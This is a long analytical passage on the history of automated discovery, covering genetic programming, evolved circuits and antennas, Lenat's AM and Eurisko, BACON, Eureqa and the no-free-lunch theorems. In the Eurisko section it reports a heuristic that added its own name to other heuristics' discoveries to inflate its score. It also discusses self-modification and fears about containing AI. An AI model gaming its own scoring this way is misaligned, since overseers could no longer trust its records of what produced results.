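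Koza and colleagues emphasize that they supplied none of the theory that engineers use to design filters, such as Kirchhoff's laws of current and voltage. The search itself did run without that theory, but SPICE applies those laws every time it simulates a circuit. The run didn't need an engineer's knowledge of filter design because the evaluator already included the knowledge needed to test a filter.

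To evolve a highpass filter, which blocks low frequencies instead of high ones, the researchers changed only the evaluator. The new run produced a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped. This is good evidence that the method is flexible, but it also shows a limitation. An engineer who has the lowpass filter can derive the highpass one with a known rule, whereas the program started again from random circuits.

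The same method produced a circuit for steering a robot to its destination as fast as possible. Over 72 destinations its total time was 1.541 hours, against a theoretical best of 1.518. The evolved circuit used the counterintuitive tactic of first steering away from nearby targets that the robot could not reach directly because of its turning circle. The researchers tried six circuit problems in all and got a satisfactory result for each on the first or second run.

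### Patents and data sheets

Koza also applied genetic programming to twelve problems that patented inventions had already solved, six in electronics and six in optics. Only one result in each group infringed the patent. The others either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a way that did not resemble the original. These differences are evidence that the researchers had not built the known answers into the search. Koza argues that the designs differed because most specifications have many solutions, which also makes them easier for a search to satisfy.

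The strongest results for originality were two inventions in control engineering, produced in 2002 by a run that lasted 28.8 days on 1,000 Pentium II processors. A controller keeps a machine at a chosen setting, as a thermostat does with a room. The most common kind, the PID controller, responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and engineers must choose how much weight to give each. The run produced rules for choosing these weights that outperformed the standard rules from 1942 and a set from the 1990s. It also produced new controllers that were not of the PID type. Koza and two colleagues received a US patent for the inventions in 2005.

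Commercial circuits are a harder test because their data sheets list a dozen or more requirements, while the evaluators for earlier circuits had rarely scored as many as four. Combining requirements into one score is difficult. If an amplifier's evaluator gives equal weight to amplification, distortion and bias (an unwanted shift in the output), a plain wire scores very well because it adds no distortion or bias. Almost any change to the wire makes its score worse, so the search can get stuck there.

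When Koza and colleagues tried to evolve an amplifier to commercial standards, they scored each circuit on 16 requirements, gave a large reward for even slight amplification, and supplied a standard four-transistor input stage. The best circuits from two runs each missed only one minimum specification. One exceeded the limit on supply current, and the other drew 112 nanoamperes of bias current, where the specification allowed less than 80. A real product would also have to work across a range of temperatures and supply voltages, and every extra condition requires more simulation.

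### The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

One evolved design did go into service, on the three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5), launched in March 2006. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for them, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative made of bent wire. Each satellite had two antennas, one on top and one underneath. In tests on a mock-up, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved ones achieved 93%. Designing and building the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's. SpaceNews reported that the computer needed only about ten hours for the initial design, so people did most of the work even on the evolved version.

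While the first evolved antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to transmit directly overhead. The first design had four identical arms, and this symmetry produces a dead spot overhead. Running the program for longer could not have helped, because every candidate in its search space had the same symmetry. The engineers recognized this, redefined each candidate as a single unbranched arm, and changed the evaluator. Within a month they had a new prototype.

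A NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, describes the changes to the algorithms as minimal. The software changes may have been small, but no solution was possible without the new arm, which people chose. The antenna, the first computer-evolved hardware in space, is good evidence that evolution can beat a professional design when people choose the search space well. It is weaker evidence that evolution beats engineers in general, because it was compared with only one contractor's antenna.

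### Circuits that exploited unplanned physics

A simulator limits a search to the physics that its programmers included. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, removed this limit by scoring every candidate on a real chip. He used a genetic algorithm to evolve the settings of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with internal connections that software can reset. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally time the signal against a clock, but Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that Thompson's circuit had no clock and no external components.

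According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, the chip was mostly copying its input to its output at generation 220, and by generation 1,400 it was identifying the tones more than half the time. After just over 4,000 generations, it produced 0 volts for one tone and 5 volts for the other. Some cells had no connecting path to the rest of the working circuit, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They presumably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that digital designers try to suppress.

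In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a stranger result from 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. One of their circuits contained no oscillator but produced the signal by working as a radio. Its tracks acted as an antenna that picked up faint waves from computers in the room, and its transistors amplified them. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) adds that Bird and Layzell often could not explain even the circuits that followed the intended rules.

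The search that produced the radio used real transistors, so it could exploit any physical effect in the room from the start. The evaluator rewarded an oscillating output whatever its source. Random changes that picked up a little interference therefore scored better than those that did not, and selection kept them and built on them. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes this search as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation", although there was no simulation. The essay treats the radio as a preview of superintelligence and infers that people will fail to contain the more powerful machines that evolution produces.

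Bird and co-authors count the radio among the few devices that have constructed their own sensors without a human designer, and they attribute this to relaxing conventional engineering constraints. The experiments show that a blind search can find solutions its designers did not imagine and cannot easily explain, which is a concern for anyone who has to rely on the result. They don't show general ability, since the radio presumably would not have worked in a room without computers.

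### The argument from Moore's law

Enthusiasts can accept that each of these designs was narrow and point instead to the trend. Koza tabulated the results that his own group produced on five successive computer systems:

| System | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
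| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The month-long run of 2002 used another 9.3 times as much computing as the group's typical run, bringing the total increase to about 130,000-fold. Koza writes that over the same period the group's work progressed from toy problems to human-competitive results, then to 20th-century patents, 21st-century patents and finally new inventions. He expected "ever-more complex human-competitive results" because "the relentless iteration of Moore's law promises increased availability of computational resources". If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, he calculated, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes a decade later and "48 seconds" after two decades, though the last figure should be about 29 seconds.

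The table supports a modest version of this. More computing clearly helped, since the slowest machine produced no qualifying results. But the Pentium system, which was 68 times as fast as the PowerPC system, produced the same number of results, although in less time. Koza can reply that the later results were harder, and the two new inventions probably were. Patent dates are a poor measure of difficulty, however, because a circuit patented in 2001 is not necessarily harder to find than one patented in 1925.

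The trend also depended on faster hardware, which did not come from genetic programming. Each step in Koza's progression took roughly ten times as much computing as the last. Another 130,000-fold increase would take 17 doublings, or about 25 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Steady improvement required exponentially growing resources, and the evolved antennas and filters did not speed up the next search.

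Kurzweil gave evolution a smaller part in his forecast. He had used genetic algorithms to tune speech-recognition software, and *The Singularity Is Near* lists them with neural networks and other methods as tools for building intelligent machines. His prediction could therefore still come true even if genetic programming does not lead to human-level AI. Michael Orlov and Moshe Sipper, who evolved programs in Java, relied more directly on genetic programming. In 2011 they predicted that evolution would be a common way to program computers within about fifty years.

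### Why nobody evolved software from scratch

In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy joked online that Google was laying off its programmers because software would now evolve by itself. Some journalists took him seriously, and he began to wonder why the joke was not true. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) looked for any case of evolution producing "non-trivial" software from scratch and without human help. Software was non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the run did not start from an earlier version of the program, though it could use existing libraries.

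Yampolskiy searched surveys of the field and its most celebrated results, and found no such case. One of his examples was AI Programmer, a 2017 system whose developers said it could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", followed by random characters that contained errors, and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He suggested that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a more accurate title for the paper.

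Selection certainly helped. The sentence has 17 characters, counting spaces, and guessing blindly among the 26 letters and a space would take about 2 × 10^24 attempts on average. But the developers had to specify the sentence in advance, and a person could have written the program in seconds.

Yampolskiy considered six explanations for the general failure:

- Researchers have programmed the algorithms badly.
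- The algorithms leave out something important about biological evolution.
- The simulated environments or evaluators are too simple.
- Computers are too slow or have too little memory.
- Software is unsuited to evolution, because no path of small improvements leads to a working program.
- Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete.

He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all made programming mistakes, and said that one would have to rule out every other explanation before rejecting Darwin. Most of his analysis concerns computing power, including how much it would take to re-run evolution, but he concludes that the problem is the space of working programs, which is very large and offers no path of gradual improvements. The difference matters for forecasting because faster computers would make up for a lack of computing power but would mostly not help a search that has no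 such path to follow.

The lack of a path of small improvements explains the evidence better. One capacitor filters a signal a little, and two can filter it better, so a circuit search can reward partial success. Arithmetic can work the same way. Spector's *Intelligence Evolving* shows a run that had to produce the formula x³ − 0.2 using only x and 0.1 as raw material. Each candidate's total error showed how close it was, and by generation 22 the run had the exact answer, x³ − 0.1 − 0.1. Most ordinary software offers much less guidance for a search. A payroll program with one instruction missing may produce nothing, and code that works in one program is often meaningless in another. The critics John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, whom Yampolskiy quotes, reported that evolved programs in the literature had at most two nested loops.

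Yampolskiy resisted this explanation at first because he thought it would also undermine the theory of evolution. If small changes cannot lead to working programs, he reasoned, they cannot lead to working animals. But evolution can succeed with organisms and still fail with programs, because organisms survive many of their mutations, while computer code is much more brittle, as Woodward and Bai point out.

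He also went too far when he extended his conclusion from software to "novel engineering designs". Koza's patented controllers and the ST5 antenna are both such designs, and the antenna took months of skilled work, well over his one-hour threshold.

### After 2026

Language models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including much that would take a person far more than an hour. Yampolskiy's diagnosis can still be correct, because these models don't evolve programs from random beginnings. They learned from a vast amount of human-written code, and most of what they write is at least close to working. They avoid the problem of blind variation rather than solving it with more computing power.

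Machines can now write software, so it was too pessimistic to infer from evolution's failure to write it that they would not do so for a long time. Yampolskiy did not make that inference. He expected AI to arrive by some other route and then make genetic programming work. His prediction was close, although he imagined the AI evaluating the variants, whereas in code evolution a language model writes them.

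Koza's forecast has also had mixed results. His schedule would have cut the 80-hour run to about three minutes by 2026. Cheaper computing has surely made searches like his easier, but it has not turned genetic programming into a general method of writing software. Orlov and Sipper's fifty-year prediction runs until about 2061, so it is still open, although people now have much less reason to want to evolve programs from scratch.

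The best evidence from genetic programming for the breadth claim is the range of fields in Koza's list, from lenses to quantum algorithms. The researchers often needed little specialist knowledge to enter a new field. For lenses, they used the table of surfaces and materials that optical designers already use to record their work. The results should have surprised anyone who expected each field to need its own search method.

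Even so, much of the breadth came from the people who set up each problem. Koza expected the method to do best where good simulators exist, an approximate solution is acceptable and small improvements are valuable. Those conditions leave out much of what people do with their minds. Success in one field also did not make the program better at the next. The software that evolved NASA's antenna could not have designed Campbell's filter, because its instructions could only add wire and turn corners.

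## AM, Eurisko and the question of who made the discovery

Koza's programs never chose what to work on. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that did. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes an earlier project that had succeeded but disappointed him. Lenat had built about a hundred simulated experts, called Beings, that cooperated to write a well-known program for recognizing arches made of blocks. They wrote it perfectly but could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each expert only the facts needed for that task. He decided that knowing the target in advance had made it too easy to reach, so for his doctorate he built a program without a set target.

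Douglas Lenat finished AM, short for Automated Mathematician, in 1976. It started from set theory and arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and some famous conjectures. Ritchie (1991) recalled in *Learning from am* that the program had seemed a very positive answer to the old question of whether computers can make original discoveries. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change its own rules, so it bears directly on the self-improvement claim.

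The results of AM and Eurisko came partly from the programs' search, partly from the representation (the notation in which they stored their concepts), and partly from Lenat, who designed both programs and intervened while they ran. How much either program shows about automated discovery depends on how much each of these contributed.

### How AM found the prime numbers

Lenat supplied AM with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics. AM stores each concept as a record with entries for its definitions, examples, generalizations, related conjectures and worth. Most entries start out empty.

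AM keeps an agenda, a ranked list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". It takes the top task, runs the heuristics filed under the concepts involved, then takes the next one. A heuristic can fill in an entry, create a concept or propose a new task. It must attach a reason to each task it proposes, such as "worthwhile to look for extreme cases". AM uses these reasons to rank the tasks and decide how much time each gets.

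*AM* (1980), a chapter by Lenat, follows one session from task 65, when the program already has numbers and multiplication and has just defined "divisors of":

1. AM looks for examples of divisors and finds 26 in about nine seconds. The divisors of 6, for instance, are 1, 2, 3 and 6.
2. A heuristic recommends extreme cases, so AM looks for numbers with very few divisors. It finds none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It finds 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and creates a concept for each group.
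3. AM picks a number with three divisors, 49, and checks which other concepts it fits. It is odd and it is a perfect square. AM tests both properties on the other ten numbers, and only "perfect square" survives.
4. AM takes the square roots of these numbers and finds that each root has exactly two divisors. The converse also holds. AM estimates the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raises the "interestingness" of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600.

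The user then typed an instruction to call these numbers "Primes".

AM then studied the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. It proposed 13 patterns and kept the two that held for all its examples. One was that every number above 1 can be written as a product of primes. When AM looked at only these products, it found exactly one for each number, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. Studying sums in the same way led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

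AM only checked examples, so it proved neither unique factorization nor Goldbach's conjecture. It predicted that the first would be useful and the second would be "cute but useless". A single rule produced both judgments, though they sound like a mathematician's. Because AM had found the primes by studying divisors, the rule favoured conjectures that linked primes to multiplication or division.

### What people contributed

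*Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, lists the tasks of a run that he considered perhaps the best overall. In the steps leading to prime numbers, AM could find divisors and factorizations only slowly, and it got better procedures from the user. The user also renamed many of the concepts. The new names did not change what AM could compute, but they make the log much easier to read as mathematics.

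Ken Haase, who partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko at MIT, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how AM got from sets to numbers. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and had derived a looser test for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called Canonize then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It replaced every element with the letter T, so that (A, B, C) and (X, Y, Z) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

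Haase objected that AM had only found a special kind of list. Lenat supplied the idea that (T, T, T) stands for everything that comes in threes. Haase acknowledged that his objection might be merely philosophical, and AM did go on to use the lists as numbers, for example by joining two of them to do addition.

His other objection is harder to answer. Canonize recognized only a few simple differences between lists and could do nothing with the lists of Ts it produced, so it worked only once. Lenat may well have intended it to be general, but he had written that it would be unfair to give AM a heuristic that could guide it in only a single situation, and AM's most important step depended on one.

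The agenda deserves more of the credit. In one experiment, Lenat made AM alternate between its highest-ranked task and a randomly chosen one, and it took about twice as long to make progress, as one would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing. AM's ranking therefore helped it make progress, even though Lenat had designed the rules behind it.

Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. But Johnson reports that after about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added heuristics for number theory, but they helped only slightly.

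### Why did AM work?

Outsiders found it hard to tell from Lenat's publications what had produced these results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate the general problem that artificial intelligence researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory the programs tested. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

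The loop was as simple as Lenat had described, but most of the complexity was inside the heuristics. The thesis listed 243 of them, but in the program they were about 150 pieces of code, some very large, because Lenat had merged rules that worked together. A reader of the list could not see how much each piece did. Daniel Bobrow had complained about Lenat's style earlier, in a message titled *Your Paper on Heuristics* (Bobrow, 1981). He told Lenat that the paper "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results" (ARPA is the American defence research agency).

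The criticism is that nobody could tell which part of the system was responsible for AM's discoveries, so nobody could predict whether the method would work elsewhere. This does not mean the discoveries were fake.

The reply began on the next page of the same journal issue. In his thesis Lenat had credited the heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, instead emphasized the representation. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts by changing those programs. The definition of a set of sets, for example, amounts to this:

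*s is a set, and every element of s is a set.*

If AM replaces "set" with "list", it gets the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, and many basic mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, so a small change to one short, meaningful definition often produces another.

Lenat (1983) gave the same explanation in *EURISKO* and admitted that, in this light, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". The explanation also accounts for why AM produced fewer useful results as it ran. As the program built concepts out of other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to a half-page definition rarely produced anything useful. Yampolskiy similarly argues that nobody evolves software from scratch because a search by small changes needs a space in which small changes often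 work.

On this account, much of the credit belongs to Lisp's designers, who had built mathematical ideas into a compact language long before AM began to search it. The heuristics still mattered, since AM also had to choose which changes to make and which results to keep.

### Heuristics that act on heuristics

At first, Lenat thought the problem was that AM's heuristics suited sets but not the arithmetic it discovered. Eurisko, which he began in 1976, was supposed to fix this by discovering new heuristics. It stores each heuristic as a concept with its own entries and worth, so a heuristic for improving concepts can also be applied to heuristics.

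Lenat describes one case in which this worked. A heuristic he calls H12 had often been successful, and another heuristic was to generalize anything that had often been successful. Eurisko therefore changed an AND to an OR in the condition that determined when H12 might be relevant. The new condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was not useful any more often. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition. Eurisko gave each of them some chance of being followed, recorded how well they did, and eventually kept that one and a variant of another.

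This is a real, if small, case of a program learning to make better changes to itself. But for years similar attempts had almost always failed. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, each a large block of Lisp that could run to more than a page, and changing a block at random usually ruined it. Lenat divided the blocks into many smaller entries with specific purposes, such as one for whatever a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules.

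Lenat had rebuilt by hand the property that AM had by luck. Eurisko then did a little of this work itself, defining about one new kind of entry for every seven heuristics it found.

In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. Lenat judged 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of entry. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

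Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own code also had mixed results. It learned that a fast test for whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower test for whether they are equal. Most of the replacements it tried in its own code caused bugs, though a few made it faster. Lenat had also stored the main control loop where Eurisko could edit it, hoping for meaningful improvements. He reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

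One new heuristic seemed much better than the rest, with a worth close to the maximum of 999. Lenat could not understand why until he watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko used these lists to rate its heuristics, so this one got a high score for discoveries that others had made. A safeguard inside the program would not have helped, because the heuristics could edit all of the program's code. Lenat finally had to protect a small part of the code from modification.

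Many other kinds of programs also exploit their scores. The incident shows that Eurisko's record of what produced each discovery is unreliable, so worths that rose during a run are poor evidence that the program was getting better at making discoveries.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game. Players of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron each designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. They chose about 50 features, such as armour, engines and weapons, for each of up to 100 ships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Tactics mattered little in most battles, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

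Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, well-armed ships, close to what most human players used. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between the new version and the old one, and looked for a general rule that explained why the winner won. The changes were random at first, but the rules it learned soon guided them. According to Johnson, Eurisko ran some 10,000 simulated battles to produce the winning fleet.

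Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5. After four exchanges, the enemy had 1 ship left and Eurisko had 46. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a terrible fleet.

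The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and most of its opponents resigned early. The organizers then changed the rules, announcing the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and unarmoured. The new rules made many of Eurisko's earlier designs illegal or useless, but its more general heuristics still applied, such as choosing solutions that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The organizers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

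Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said that neither could have won alone. Each morning, after the program had run overnight for about 12 hours of machine time, he deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He said that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, but that it would have wasted enormous amounts of time on mistakes without him.

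The percentages are Lenat's impression, since he did not measure either contribution separately. He argued that the game had too many possible fleets for a systematic or random search, but he did not report what a plain evolutionary algorithm would have achieved with the same simulator. The best evidence that the learned heuristics mattered comes from a different experiment, in which Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals. Random mutation made almost no progress in that experiment, while heuristics that changed related features together, for example by thickening both the fur and the layer of fat, led to rapid improvement.

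The fleet may also have been closer to what human players could design than the story suggests. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, with heavy armour and few large weapons. That player probably worked without a comparable program, and if so, a person could find most of the idea too.

Much of what Eurisko found depended on flaws in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that few of its findings would apply to real navies. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because it didn't assume that fleets in the game should resemble fleets at sea. The wins are good evidence that a program can find designs that experienced players overlook in an unfamiliar set of rules, but much weaker evidence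 of its ability in fields where people have already explored the obvious possibilities.

Lenat likewise concluded that such programs have their best chances in fields that people have barely explored and that a computer can simulate. His other main success was in one such field, the design of three-dimensional microchips. Even there, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and a Stanford engineer, James Gibbons, had to tell the team that Eurisko was working at the wrong level of detail.

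### What the recovered source code can settle

Lenat did not release Eurisko's code, so for four decades outsiders could not check any of this. The 2009 post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* complained that nobody had confirmed his results and asked whether the whole thing might be "a gigantic case of Clever Hans". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it.

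Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer reading his thesis searched for the file names it mentioned and found AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller in an archive of Stanford's old computer system. White_Flame (2023) explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko in a modern version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes".

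The discovery shows that Eurisko was a real, working program. Researchers can now examine its heuristics instead of relying on the kind of descriptions that Ritchie and Hanna criticized. But a working program does not show that anyone has reproduced its most famous results. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for starting the program but reports no fleets or discoveries.

We also can't determine from the code alone how much Lenat's morning interventions contributed, because he made those decisions outside the program. Someone could test this by starting Eurisko from the original twenty-ship fleet and leaving it alone for as many simulated battles as it had in 1981. The 40% of the credit that Lenat gave the program would look too low if Eurisko repeatedly found a fleet of the winning kind, but might be too high if it usually filled up with worthless heuristics, as he feared. Running the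 same simulator with random changes and no learned heuristics would show how much the heuristics added.

### A self-improving program that stalled

People who worry about an intelligence explosion have long been interested in Eurisko. LessWrong, a website where many of them write, calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Yudkowsky once described it as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

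He discussed the program in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He treated Eurisko's changes to its own heuristics as real self-improvement, but argued that the program stalled because each improvement led to too few others (in his nuclear pile analogy, *k* was below 1). This did not surprise him, since Eurisko made its changes either blindly or by following simple rules.

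That fits what Lenat reported, but the evidence is less exact for Eurisko than for AM, whose falling success rate he measured. The main evidence is that Lenat stopped working on Eurisko and turned to another project. For every new field, people had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand. Lenat concluded that the program lacked general knowledge, and in the 1980s he began Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts that people would write for computers to use.

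Lenat explained each obstacle differently, saying first that AM needed better heuristics, then that Eurisko needed a better representation, and finally that it needed common sense. Each time, people had to supply most of what was missing. This is good evidence against the idea that a program will start improving rapidly as soon as it can edit its own rules. Eurisko could edit its heuristics, its representation and even its control loop, but it made only occasional improvements.

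Eurisko's stalling is only weak evidence against the speed claim. Even someone sure that sufficiently capable machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate would not have expected it of a program with no common sense, running on a personal computer in 1981. Suppose Eurisko had a 99% chance of stalling if the speed claim is true and a 100% chance if it is false. Then its stalling should lower a 20% probability that the claim is true to about 19.8%. The self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 start with far more knowledge than Eurisko had, so its failure is also weak evidence about whether they will stall.

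Eurisko's record doesn't give enthusiasts much support either. When readers of the 2009 post discussed rebuilding Eurisko, Yudkowsky objected that improvised self-modification "is a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough", though he did not think Eurisko itself had gone far enough. His warning depends on what a much more capable program would do, which Eurisko's record can't establish.

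### BACON and Eureqa

The same question about credit arises for programs that find laws in scientific data. BACON, which Pat Langley developed in the late 1970s and extended with Herbert Simon and others, rediscovered several laws of physics with a few simple heuristics. It computes the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, or their product if one rises as the other falls. If a quantity stays constant, the program reports a law.

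Consider three imaginary planets whose distances from their star, *D*, are 1, 4 and 9, and whose orbits take times *P* of 1, 8 and 27:

| *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*, which rises. It then multiplies *D*/*P* by *D*²/*P*. The result, *D*³/*P*², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

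BACON found the formula without being told which powers to use, but its programmers had chosen the two quantities for it to compare. Kepler had to pick those quantities out of everything he might have measured or calculated about the planets, at a time when nobody knew such a law existed. He deserves the credit for that part of the discovery, since the programmers already knew his answer.

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University developed Eureqa, which used genetic programming to search a much wider range of formulas. In 2009 they reported in the journal *Science* that their method had found laws of motion in measurements of real devices, including a double pendulum, which swings chaotically. They wrote that it did this without any prior knowledge of physics.

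Finding a conserved quantity is harder than finding a formula that fits the data, because many useless formulas are also constant. For example, sin²*x* + cos²*x* always equals 1, however the pendulum moves. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each candidate on whether it correctly predicted how the measured quantities changed in relation to one another. Trivially constant formulas predict nothing about the pendulum, so they score badly.

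Schmidt and Lipson had looked for Hamiltonians and Lagrangians, two kinds of formula from which physicists derive a system's motion. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer objected in 2012 that the method's scoring rules for these formulas already contained Hamilton's equations of motion and Newton's second law. Some such knowledge is hard to avoid. If a pendulum's energy stays constant, so does the square of its energy, and rewarding constancy alone doesn't identify which of the two is the Hamiltonian. Preferring short formulas helps, but short formulas are not always the physically important ones.

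If the objection is right, Eureqa found how general laws apply to a particular device but did not discover the laws. That is still useful, because working out the formula for a double pendulum by hand takes some skill. Koza's filters raised a similar problem, since the circuit simulator already applied Kirchhoff's laws. The problem matters more for Eureqa, because Schmidt and Lipson presented physical laws as the discovery.

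## Theorems on what a search can and cannot produce

Hillar and Sommer's objection to Eureqa concerned only that program's scoring rules. Some critics make a similar objection to every program, arguing that mathematics forbids a search from yielding more than its designers put into it. If they are right, no program could evolve into something cleverer than the people who wrote it. The theorems they cite are sound, so the dispute is about what follows from them.

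### No search is best on every problem

The best-known result comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, *f*, is any way of assigning scores to candidates. An algorithm, *a*, is any rule for choosing the next untried candidate from the scores seen so far. For any two algorithms, any number of looks *m* and any series of scores *d*:

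sum over all *f* of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = sum over all *f* of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

If every possible problem is equally likely, all search algorithms have the same chance of producing any given series of scores, so they perform equally well on average.

In a small example, three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. A search may test two candidates and keep the better score.

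| Scores of A, B, C | Best of A and B | Best of A and C | Best of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Using the first score to choose what to try next doesn't help. Suppose a search tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. If A scored 1, the search already has the best possible score. If A scored 0, C scores 1 in exactly half of the remaining problems. The average is 3/4 again, because A's score carries no information about the other two.

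This looks bad for evolutionary algorithms, which rely on good candidates resembling other good candidates. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all problems, a search that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill.

But almost none of those problems are worth solving to anyone. The earlier example had 256 eight-bit strings, each with a score from 0 to 8. There are 9^256 ways to assign such scores, or about 10^244, and counting the ones is just one of them. Nearly all the others are tables of random numbers. Fewer than one in a million has a description even 20 bits shorter than the table itself.

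A little regularity is enough to make one search better than another. Suppose A, B and C lie in a row and the score changes at most once along it, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Checking A and C finds a 1 in five of the six remaining problems, while checking either other pair finds one in only four.

Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. But sceptics can fairly cite their warning that the existence of some structure is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm. If 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 were the only possible problems, looking at the two ends would succeed half the time, and looking at A and B would always succeed. The algorithm has to match the structure, but under the theorem that match could come from a designer's knowledge, luck, or information from an earlier search.

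According to Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, Wolpert later showed that, averaged evenly over all possible problems, picking the algorithm that did worst on fresh test data works as well as picking the one that did best. This makes it even clearer that such an average can't describe our world. If the average ruled out progress by machines, it would rule out progress by human scientists, who also learn from experience.

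### Active information

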